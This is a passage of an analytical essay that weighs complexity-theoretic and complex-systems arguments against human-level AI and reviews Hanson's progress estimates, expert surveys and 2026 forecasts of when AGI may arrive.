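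The proof assumes that no fast method, even one that makes random choices, can solve NP-hard problems. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The assumption has to cover methods that make random choices because the proof uses random sampling. Nobody has found a fast method for an NP-hard problem or proved that none exists, but most computer scientists believe the assumption, and the critics of the proof don't dispute it.

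### The learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she has time for. Each example pairs a situation *s* with something a person might do in it, *b*, both written as strings of ones and zeros. The examples come from a probability distribution, *D*. In each situation, some set of behaviours *B*ₛ counts as human-like, out of the set *B* of all possible behaviours. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than a limit *K*, that satisfies

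Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

where *n* is the length of the situations. In words, the program must choose a human-like behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would. The margin *ε*(*n*) can be very small, as long as it is at least 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d* once *n* is large. For example, if 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time. With *n* = 100 and *d* = 2, the program would have to succeed 1.01 per cent of the time.

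Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning, and they make it easier for Dr. Ingenia in other ways too. Her data contain no errors, she can use any method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and she needs only a small chance of finding a good program. They also grant that human thought is a form of computation, so a suitable program must exist. They argue that real engineers face a harder problem, so if this one is intractable, theirs must be too.

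### How the proof works

The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives examples that each consist of a string of *n* bits and a one-bit answer. Either some short, efficient program gets every answer right, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which. It sounds easy, but van Rooij and colleagues show that it is intractable by drawing on Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, who proved that learning efficient programs is NP-hard. They then argue as follows:

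1. Suppose that some fast method, *M*, solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give *M* the examples from the puzzle, treating the strings as situations and the answers as behaviours.
3. Test the program that *M* produces on new examples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program, because *M* may fail on any single run. If it succeeded once in 100 runs on average, the chance that all of 500 runs failed would be under 1 per cent.
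5. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

All these steps are fast, so *M* would give a fast way to solve an NP-hard problem. If no such way exists, then *M* can't exist either. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

They conclude that any AI system created "within the next few decades or so" is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They apply this to whole minds and to single abilities such as language and perception, and they call existing systems "decoys". The Dutch trade magazine Computable reported the result more strongly, writing that there will never be enough computing power to create human-level intelligence by machine learning.

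### Guerzhoy's reply

The data in step 2 have nothing to do with people, and Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof fails there. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, and such a method might be useless on an artificial puzzle. The proof succeeds only if *M* has to learn from every distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof's appendix requires this, but AI-by-Learning is then the general problem of learning any efficient function from examples, and computer scientists have long known that some such functions can't be learned.

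Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by replacing "situations" with photographs and "behaviours" with labels, which leaves the mathematics unchanged. The proof would then imply that machines can't learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, though they have done so since 2012. It would even imply that they can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

Human behaviour, like photographs, is highly structured. Chess players nearly always make legal moves, and writers seldom put words in random order. A learning method can use such regularities if it has a suitable inductive bias, a built-in tendency to find some kinds of pattern more easily than others. Convolutional networks learned to classify photographs because their design suited the way photographs are organized. The theorem doesn't show that no bias suits human behaviour as a whole, though nobody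 may ever find one. An earlier presentation of the theorem included a similar limit. According to Neerlandistiek (2024), the theorem held "without additional assumptions on the class of models", and an inductive bias is often such an assumption.

To repair the proof, its supporters would first need to define "human-like" mathematically, so that they could reason about human data in particular. Van Rooij has defended the theorem in a post that Guerzhoy cites, pointing out that *D* is not completely arbitrary because a computer must be able to sample from it efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that this condition still allows data that no one has shown to arise from human behaviour, such as the output of a cryptographic function designed to be impossible to reverse.

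Another possible repair is to argue that people can compute such functions with pen and paper, so some human behaviour would be impossible to learn. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody could learn to predict a person's coded messages without the secret key, but he doesn't find this failure interesting, and other people couldn't predict the messages either. If the data included the person's working, the task might become much easier.

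His objection also undermines the claim that real engineers must have a harder task than Dr. Ingenia. Van Rooij and colleagues made her task easier by giving her perfect data, but they also made it harder by allowing *D* to be almost anything. Guerzhoy claims only that it is still an open question whether a machine can learn human-like behaviour.

Language models give another reason to doubt that the theorem applies to people. Van Rooij and colleagues write that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard. But suppose that 500 words in a vocabulary of 50,000 could sensibly come next in a passage. A random guess would be one of them 1 per cent of the time, while a model that writes fluent paragraphs picks one nearly every time. The passages can be long, so the model's success isn't limited to trivially small inputs. Van Rooij and colleagues reply to examples like this that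 the likeness to people disappears under rigorous testing. Such tests can show that a model differs from people, but the theorem implies the much stronger claim that it should do hardly better than chance.

### Worst cases and typical cases

"NP-hard" describes the worst case. If the usual assumption is right, no method is fast on every input of an NP-hard problem, but a method may still be fast on most inputs or on the ones that matter. One example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. It is NP-hard, and the number of possible routes through 85,900 cities has more than 386,000 digits. Yet according to the writer Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, researchers have solved a problem of that size exactly. By 2007, they had also found a route through about 1.9 million cities that was at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest.

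Guerzhoy gives the example of SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. SAT is NP-hard in general, but there is a fast method for the version in which each condition involves only two statements. The general result therefore doesn't show whether a particular case of SAT is hard. Similarly, learning from human behaviour is one case of learning from examples, and the theorem doesn't show that this case is hard.

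Even a proof that NP-hard problems have no fast solution would leave this open. Nanashima (2023), in *Learning Theory in Heuristica and Pessiland*, describes "Heuristica", a hypothetical world in which problems in NP are hard in the worst case but easy on average. Nobody has ruled out that we live in it. Hirahara, who proved the hardness result behind the Ingenia Theorem, worked with Nanashima on *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, which constructs an algorithm that would be efficient in Heuristica and could learn to continue the output of any efficient random process. If human behaviour comes from such a process, a machine in Heuristica could learn to predict it even though the theorem was true.

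### Children and evolution

Children learn to behave like the people around them, largely from examples. If that task is intractable, it is hard to see how they manage it. Van Rooij and colleagues partly answer this by distinguishing running a program from finding it. Their theorem still holds if every program that Dr. Ingenia considers runs quickly, so adults can think efficiently even if engineers can't work out the program behind their thinking from their behaviour. But this doesn't explain how children learn to think.

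A fuller answer would be that evolution prepares a child's brain for the task. But that preparation is an inductive bias, and if a child with the right bias can learn from human examples, the theorem gives no reason why a machine with the right bias could not.

Evolution only had to produce animals that survived and reproduced, whereas Dr. Ingenia has to match a given record of behaviour. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out human evolution, or engineers using a similar process of trial and selection. Cotra's estimate of 10^41 operations for repeating evolution's work is enormous, but it doesn't multiply with every extra bit in the description of a situation. Evolution may have been lucky, as Shulman and Bostrom warned, but low odds of success are a different obstacle from the one in the theorem.

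### Imitating people and outperforming them

Dr. Ingenia's program has to do what people do. A chess program that makes typical human mistakes could pass her test while one that beats every human player fails, because the stronger program would often make moves that no person would. Good's intelligence explosion needs a program that is better than people at design, even if it works in an inhuman way.

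Developers already train for that goal. After training a model on human text, they train it further on problems whose answers a computer can check. This later stage no longer requires the model to resemble a person, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

Designing better machines may be intractable too, but Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, points out that limits on fast computation would plausibly apply to brains as well as to computers. He writes that to defeat humanity, robots would need only better rules of thumb than evolution gave us, not a fast way to solve every NP problem. Machines could therefore overtake people at a task that neither could do perfectly, though this doesn't show that they will find better rules of thumb.

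### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith claim that human-level machines are impossible for a different mathematical reason. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that intelligence comes from a complex system, the brain and nervous system, which nobody can model well enough to run on a computer. Simon (2023) explains in a review of the book that a complex system in their sense has a steady source of energy that keeps it from settling down and a changing boundary with its surroundings, and that tiny differences in it can have large effects later.

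*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) restates the argument in terms of ergodicity. In an ergodic process, one case followed for long enough has the same average as many cases observed together. Its example of a non-ergodic process is a bet that multiplies a gambler's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average over many gamblers grows by 5 per cent a round, but a win and a loss together multiply a gambler's money by 0.9. After 100 rounds, gamblers who each began with £100 have about £13,000 on average, while one with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 52 pence.

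The example shows that knowing the average of many cases may not help predict any one of them. Landgrebe and Smith argue that machine learning has a similar weakness. A low error on past data guarantees a low error on future data only if both come from the same distribution, and human life keeps producing situations outside the distribution of the past data. They conclude that no machine will ever achieve general intelligence.

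But people also have to deal with new situations using what they learned from old ones. Landgrebe and Smith say the brain can respond well to such situations without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. They also accept that the brain is entirely physical, so at least one physical system can do what they say machines cannot. They reply that engineers can't copy the brain because they would need its equations and the starting state of roughly 10^26 particles. That is a good reason not to simulate a brain particle by particle, but a machine could be intelligent without being a model of a brain.

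Saba, in *AI without Fear*, another review of the book, replies that people can build systems they can't model. His example is a program that rewrites itself while running. Nobody has a general method for predicting what such programs will do, but a computer can still run them. Landgrebe and Smith could object that a self-rewriting program is still an algorithm, and that no algorithm can reproduce what a brain does, but this assumes the conclusion they are trying to prove. They already accept that language models partially model a complex system, for instance by producing mostly correct grammar, and they give no way to measure how much a partial model can do.

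Smith also acknowledged, in a University at Buffalo article (2022), that machine learning can outperform people in confined settings with fixed rules. Much of the work in Good's loop falls between such a setting and the open world, because a chip or a program has to meet definite tests, but someone has to decide which tests matter.

Landgrebe and Smith make a stronger case when they criticize test scores. They cite OpenAI's decision in February 2026 to stop reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. It had also found that leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. These faults bias scores in both directions, since leaked answers raise them and tests that reject correct solutions lower them. Landgrebe and Smith say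 that bad tests can't prove intelligence impossible. But they predict that models will fail on constantly renewed tests with material absent from their training. Rising scores on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games already make that prediction less likely to be true.

### Why neither argument gives a date

Suppose the Ingenia Theorem did apply to human behaviour, and the work doubled with every extra bit, as it does with the lock. If computing power doubled every two years, engineers could handle one more bit every two years, or 100 more in two centuries. A page of text with 2,000 characters takes about 16,000 bits to store, so learning to respond to whole pages would take more than 30,000 years. The theorem doesn't specify this rate of growth, but a problem that is intractable in this way would still be out of reach after two centuries of progress. The period that van Rooij and colleagues give,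 "the next few decades or so", doesn't come from the mathematics.

If sound, the theorem would also apply only to machines that have to learn from examples of behaviour. It doesn't rule out brain emulation, however long the scanning might take, because a brain scan contains information that those examples don't. It also doesn't rule out machines that learn by practice, for the same reason that it doesn't rule out evolution.

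Landgrebe and Smith's "ever" also gives no timescale. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, argues that they have shown only a practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques. If he is right, the wait depends on when someone finds better techniques, which their argument gives no way to estimate.

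## Where the figure of centuries came from, and what forecasters say now

The mathematical arguments against human-level AI give no date, and most people who named one didn't explain how they reached it. Hofstadter's estimate of a couple of centuries was an impression, and Brooks's was partly a joke. Robin Hanson did calculate his estimate, using a simple method he described in 2012 that put human-level AI centuries away.

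### Hanson's calculation

Hanson did AI research at Lockheed and NASA from 1985 to 1993, before he became an economist. In 2012 he presented a paper at UAI, a conference on probability in AI, and considered how the field had changed since he presented at another AI conference 21 years earlier. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that AI had come 5 to 10 per cent of the way from its abilities 20 years earlier to human ability, at least in the areas he knew best. He had noticed no acceleration. A few others at the conference who had been in the field for 20 years roughly agreed.

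If a field covers a share *f* of the distance in 20 years and keeps the same pace, the whole distance takes

*T* = 20 / *f*

years. A share of 5 per cent gives 20/0.05 = 400 years, and 10 per cent gives 200. Twenty of those years have already passed, so 380 or 180 remain. Hanson himself concluded only that human-level AI was probably a hundred years away or more, and possibly many centuries, if the pace stayed the same.

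Over the next five years he put the question to other researchers he met at talks and workshops. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), a page the research group later extended, lists their answers. The last column below shows the result of applying the formula to each answer.

| Year | Researcher | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Pace | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | Steady | 380 |
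| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | Steady | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given | Over 1,980 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | Not given | 80 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given | None |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
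| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slower | 380 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | Not given | 380 |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster | 380 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | Already at human level | Not given | None |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster | 180 |
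| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster | 380 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not given | Over 3,980 |

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) puts the median of Hanson's answers at 372 years from 2020, or the year 2392. This apparently precise figure is exactly what a single answer of 5 per cent in 2012 produces: 400 years, minus the 20 already past and the 8 between 2012 and 2020.

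### What the calculation assumes

The formula works only if people can measure the distance, and the answers suggest that they can't. Faltings and Kautz both thought that machines had reached human level at constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in drawing up a timetable) two decades earlier, but Rossi, an expert in the closely related field of constraint reasoning, said 10 per cent. For language, Cardie's answer points to 2093 and Kautz's to 2196. Dividing by a small fraction magnifies such differences. Nobody looking back over a career can tell 4 per cent from 5, yet answering 4 instead of 5 adds a century to the result.

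Hanson's formula also uses a constant rate of progress. AI Impacts counted nine people's views on whether the pace had changed in their subfields. Four had seen progress speed up, three had seen no change and two had seen it slow down. Even moderate acceleration would shorten the wait considerably. Suppose a field covers 5 per cent of the distance in its first 20 years, then 10, 20 and 40 per cent in the next three 20-year periods. It has covered 75 per cent after 80 years and, if the pace keeps doubling, finishes within another ten. Counted from the end of the first period, the wait is under 70 years, compared with 380 at a constant pace.

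There was reason to expect progress to accelerate, because computers improved enormously during the years Hanson asked about. At one doubling every two years, computing power grows about a thousandfold in 20 years. If a thousandfold increase covers 5 per cent of the distance, the other 95 per cent takes 19 more such increases, or a factor of 10^57. Cotra's estimate of the computation needed to repeat the whole of evolution is only about 4 × 10^16 times what Google used to train PaLM. Since evolution did produce human intelligence, an extrapolation that requires far more computation than that has probably gone wrong. This objection holds only if computing power limits AI. If progress depends on new ideas, and people have them at the same rate however fast their machines are, the remaining 95 per cent could take 380 years without requiring any such increase in computing power.

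The date also depends on which subfields a human-level machine needs. AI Impacts assumed that such a machine would arrive when the median subfield reached human level. If it needs every subfield, the date depends on the slowest one, which by Husfeldt's answer would take more than 4,000 years from when he started counting. But a machine could be very capable without explaining itself to people. A subfield can also lose its importance. In the 1990s, knowledge representation largely meant finding ways to write facts down so that a program could reason with them. Language models pick up many facts from text without anyone writing them down in that form.

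Hanson defended the method in 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He thought people who had worked in AI for a long time could best judge how much work remained, because they had seen how many kinds of problems there are. A veteran can list the simplifications that make Go easier than most real problems, while a newcomer who watches a program win at Go may conclude that machines will soon be able to do everything, as people did with chess in the 1960s.

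He added that innovation is seldom "lumpy", meaning concentrated in a few large jumps. Records of the best locomotive of each period, for example, show mostly small improvements. If AI progress were as lumpy as possible and the average wait were 200 years, human-level AI would have a half per cent chance of arriving in any given year, including the next. If progress instead consists of many small steps, it will take 200 years, give or take about 10 per cent. This is a good argument against human-level AI suddenly arriving next year, but much weaker support for the 200-year figure, since small steps can follow one another faster and faster.

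### The same arithmetic with more people

In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers a similar question, but had each measure progress from the year they entered their area. If a researcher had seen 20 per cent of the distance covered in five years, the whole distance would take 25 years at that rate, leaving 20 years from 2016, or 16 from 2020. The median of 107 answers was 36 years from 2020, or 2056. Hanson's much smaller group had given a figure ten times as long.

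Hanson suggested that the difference came from experience, because he had asked only people with at least 20 years in their field. When AI Impacts checked this, researchers with less than ten years' experience gave a median of 24 years, those with at least ten gave 86, and those with at least 20 gave 142. So experience explains part of the gap, though the most senior group had only eight people and their figure was still less than half of Hanson's.

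Veterans may have a sounder sense of how hard the problems are, but they can also get a longer estimate simply because most of the progress was recent. Suppose a field covered 2 per cent of the distance in 15 slow years and 8 per cent in the next five. A veteran of all 20 years correctly reports 10 per cent, and the formula gives another 180 years. A colleague who arrived for the last five correctly reports 8 of the 98 per cent that remained, and the formula gives about 56. In the 2016 survey, 67 per cent of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

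The two groups also worked in different subfields. The 2016 sample included only machine learning researchers, so it left out people working in subfields such as analogical reasoning and knowledge representation. If one of those subfields turns out to be essential and slow to progress, the forecast of 36 years is too short.

By 2023 the estimate had shortened again. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report a median of 19 years by this method, which gives 2042. Most of their respondents had also seen progress speed up. Some other calculations still give very distant dates. In a review of forecasting models that the paper cites, a model based on counting insights has a median later than the year 3000, two others have medians after 2100, and Cotra's comparison with biology gives 2052. Each result depends on a choice of what to count, as Hanson's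 does.

### Progress since then in Hanson's subfields

Hanson asked people to judge a subfield as researchers had conceived it 20 years earlier. Otherwise, they could define it in hindsight by its successes. It is fair to check their answers by the same rule.

At Cardie's rate of 1 per cent a year, language would be about a third of the way to human ability by 2026, and at Kautz's rate about 15 per cent of the way. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested language models on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from real jobs and had experienced workers make over 60,000 evaluations. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded at about 60 per cent of tasks that take a person around an hour and a half, and by the third quarter of 2025 at more than 70 per cent. The study used only tasks that a language model could plausibly attempt and counted work of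 barely sufficient quality as a success, so the result doesn't mean that models are 70 per cent of the way to human ability. But if the field had covered only a third of the distance, its models would be unlikely to produce usable work on most of these tasks.

The most impressive demonstration Hanson saw at the 2012 conference was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Judges found 26.7 per cent of its sentences true, and only 7.9 per cent both true and worth mentioning. He thought this was a good result for such a hard problem. Current models can describe a photograph and often what the objects in it are for.

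Progress in Mitchell's subfield, analogical reasoning, is harder to judge. A standard exercise is a letter puzzle: if *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to? Language models can solve many simple puzzles like this, but the scores on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games are better evidence. At Mitchell's estimated rate of 5 per cent in 20 years, analogical reasoning would be less than 9 per cent of the way in 2026. That is hard to reconcile with a model that works out the rules of most of those games.

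The physical subfields have moved more slowly, and robots are still far from a child's skill with unfamiliar objects. Dollar's figure for grasping, under 1 per cent in 20 years, implies a wait of about two thousand years. But he had already noticed progress accelerating when he gave that figure, and so had Legault for robotics as a whole. Their answers are better evidence that robotic hands are difficult to develop than they are for any particular date.

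Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, uses Hanson's survey as an example of a general mistake. He thinks extrapolation works fairly well for tasks that machines can already do to some degree, but badly for tasks they can't yet do at all. Scores on a new ability often stay near zero for years and then rise quickly, so a straight line through the early scores can put success centuries away. He reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, which doesn't include question answering, programming or mathematics.

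Erdil's alternative starts from an upper limit of about 10^45 operations on the computation evolution could have used to find the brain's learning method. He supposes that developers had used between 10^26 and 10^30 by early 2025, which leaves 15 to 19 tenfold increases, and that each increase is equally likely to be the one that succeeds. He expects three of them by 2030, which gives a roughly 20 per cent chance of success by then, and he halves that to allow for errors in the model. The assumption that all the increases are equally likely is as hard to defend as Hanson's constant pace. At one doubling every two years, even 19 tenfold increases would take about 126 years, so this method gives an estimate of centuries only if hardware improves more slowly than it has in the past.

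### Brooks, Ford's survey and Hanson's later date

In *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), IEEE Spectrum asked ten technologists when computers would be as capable as the brain. Brooks answered a different question, about when machines would be recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans. He expected that to take well over a hundred years, "Maybe many hundred years". Good's intelligence explosion doesn't require consciousness. Brooks estimated 50 to 100 years for machines with a dog's intelligence and consciousness.

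Hanson was the only other panellist to mention centuries. He expected computers as capable as the brain within a century or so if people managed to emulate brains, and in two to four centuries if they did not. Kurzweil said 2029, the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt said the twenty-first century, and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber said "Soon". Even Marcus, a persistent critic of neural networks, thought machines might read and reason about new situations as fluently as people in 20 to 50 years, or between 2037 and 2067.

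A year later the writer Martin Ford interviewed 23 prominent AI researchers and entrepreneurs for his book *Architects of Intelligence*. He asked each for the year by which human-level AI would have at least a 50 per cent chance of existing, as he explains in an extract on the site of his publisher, Packt. Five declined and most of the other 18 answered anonymously. Kurzweil gave the earliest date, 2029, and Brooks the latest, 2200. Luckbox's *When Will Science Achieve AI* gives the average as 2099, though several people expected human-level AI within 20 years.

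Nobody in Ford's survey put the even chance as much as two centuries ahead. Brooks's date, the latest, was 182 years away. He did not get it from Hanson's formula either. Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* reports that Brooks thought AI had come only 1 per cent of the way to human intelligence. At a constant pace, 1 per cent in the roughly sixty years since researchers named the field would imply about 6,000 years in total. Brooks must therefore have expected progress to speed up, even though he rejected Kurzweil's forecast as "nonsense". Kurzweil attributed such long estimates to "engineer's pessimism", the habit of projecting progress along a straight line.

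Brooks has moved his date later. In *AGI Has Been Delayed* he gave 2300, a century beyond his answer to Ford.

After large language models appeared, Hanson gave an earlier date. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he put his median for human-level AI, which the editors defined as a machine that matches or exceeds most humans in every learning, reasoning or intellectual domain, at roughly 2150. He was unsure of the year but "pretty sure" that it would not come within thirty years, and offered to bet on that. He may still have held to his old calculation, because he thought brain emulation slightly more likely than language models to reach human level first, and 2150 falls between the century or so he had allowed for emulation and the two to four centuries he had allowed without it.

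One of his reasons was personal. In 1983 dramatic demonstrations persuaded him that human-level AI was near, and he left graduate school to work on it. He had since learned that similar ones had appeared in every decade since 1950. His other reason was that employers pay far more in total for human workers than for machines, and AI's share of the spending was tiny and growing very slowly. That share is a sound measure of how much work AI does now, but a poor guide to the distant future, because a technology with a hundredth of a per cent of the market needs only ten doublings to reach 10 per cent.

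### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts has also asked researchers directly for dates. Its surveys define "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labour" as the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions concern feasibility rather than adoption. The results below are the years by which respondents as a group saw a 50 per cent chance of reaching each milestone. They come from Grace and colleagues and, for 2024, from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

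| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap is strange because a job consists of tasks. If machines can do every task, they can do every job, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the gap exists.

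Physical work seems unlikely to explain the difference between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. The word "task" may make people think of writing and programming, and "occupation" of plumbers, but both definitions include physical work. Respondents to the 2023 survey also didn't consistently expect machines to master intellectual work before manual work. They expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers, fold laundry and assemble Lego from instructions within a decade or so, but to replace surgeons and AI researchers much later. The late tasks included both wiring a house and proving theorems good enough to publish.

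The order of the questions may explain more. Grace and colleagues asked about four occupations, and then asked for one likely to be among the last to be automated, before they asked for a date for full automation, so respondents had a difficult case in mind when they answered. Those who gave dates for every task had no such prompt. They were also told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, an instruction that the questions about jobs did not include.

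Hanson saw the gap as a reason to distrust the earlier date. He argued that people thinking about abstract, distant things trust simple theories and overlook awkward details, whereas a question about jobs reminds them of those details. He may be right, but picturing the hardest job can also make people too pessimistic. AI Impacts could test the effect by asking half of its respondents to name the hardest task before they estimate when high-level machine intelligence will arrive. If their estimates were decades later than the other half's, the prompt would account for much of the gap.

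Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, respondents who gave a year for each of several probabilities put a 50 per cent chance of machines doing every task 17 years away. Among those who instead gave a probability for each of several years, the figure was 34 years.

Until recently, the date for occupations was the best support from expert surveys for a very long wait. It was 142 years away in the 2022 survey, 93 years in 2023 and about 74 in the most recent one. The latest results were already more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026, and only about 10 per cent of the invited researchers had replied. Portfolio notes that the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its names.

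Researchers' shorter forecasts have been reasonably good. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked milestones for which experts had predicted dates in 2016 and found six predictions too early and six too late, mostly by a little. This is evidence against a general bias towards optimism, but being right about poker within three years doesn't show that anyone can predict developments as far off as 2098.

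### Forecasts of 2026 and the remaining 20 per cent

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. It defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the expert's median estimate for the year was 2050. Superforecasters gave the same probability and a median year of 2047.

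This definition excludes physical work, yet its date is later than the 2042 that AI Impacts obtained for all tasks, including physical ones. The two forecasts came from different groups of people, but the comparison is another reason to doubt that forecasts differ because some include physical work and others don't.

The panel may be too cautious about the near future. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. The same experts expected 8 hours by 2030. METR's figures for 2023 to 2025 imply that its 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months. If the 80 per cent horizon grew at that pace, it would go from 3.1 hours to 8 in about seven months.

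Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, give an earlier date. In July 2026 about 1,900 of them put the arrival of the first general AI system at October 2032. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* explains that the site's definition includes robotics, which makes it harder to meet than one limited to office work, but the definition doesn't require long projects or new scientific ideas. 80,000 Hours also suspects that most of the forecasts come from people already strongly interested in AI.

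Forecasts have moved both earlier and later. Grace and colleagues report that the Metaculus median fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. By July 2026 it had moved about a year later. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, moved their dates later during 2025. Two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved theirs earlier again in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*. Over a longer period, the trend is clearly towards earlier dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a shift in expert forecasts over five years from the middle of the century towards the near term, with prediction markets and models based on computing power now centred on the 2030s.

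A singularity could still come well after human-level AI. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave a median chance of 10 per cent that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and 60 per cent within thirty. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which 22.3 per cent said that general AI already existed and 3.9 per cent said that nobody could build it. Just over half thought it needed a fundamental discovery, but only 12.7 per cent thought superintelligence might take more than 25 years. The sample is small and the answers depend on how each person defines the terms, but most of the researchers who think a discovery is needed don't expect it to take centuries.

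Any remaining support for "centuries" is most likely to be found in the 20 per cent chance that the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives to AGI arriving after 2100. If AGI does arrive before 2100, the institute gives a 25 per cent chance that it comes by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance that it comes by 2065. Multiplying by the 80 per cent chance of arrival by 2100 gives overall chances of 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. These results are approximate because the figures are medians from a group, not one person's forecast.

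The last 20 per cent covers arrival in 2110, arrival in 2400 and no arrival at all. It also covers futures in which a catastrophe or a ban ends the research, or in which such systems exist but most of the panel won't call them AGI. How much of it lies centuries away depends on how one extends the forecast past 2100. Between 2065 and 2100, the chance that AGI has not yet arrived halves, from 40 to 20 per cent. If it kept halving every 35 years, less than 2 per cent would be left by 2226, two hundred years from now. But if a deep obstacle had turned up in every future without AGI by 2100, nearly all of the 20 per cent could lie beyond 2226. The panel's answers fit both assumptions. To make two centuries the central estimate, as Hofstadter did in 2008, a forecaster would have to put at least half of the probability two centuries away or later.
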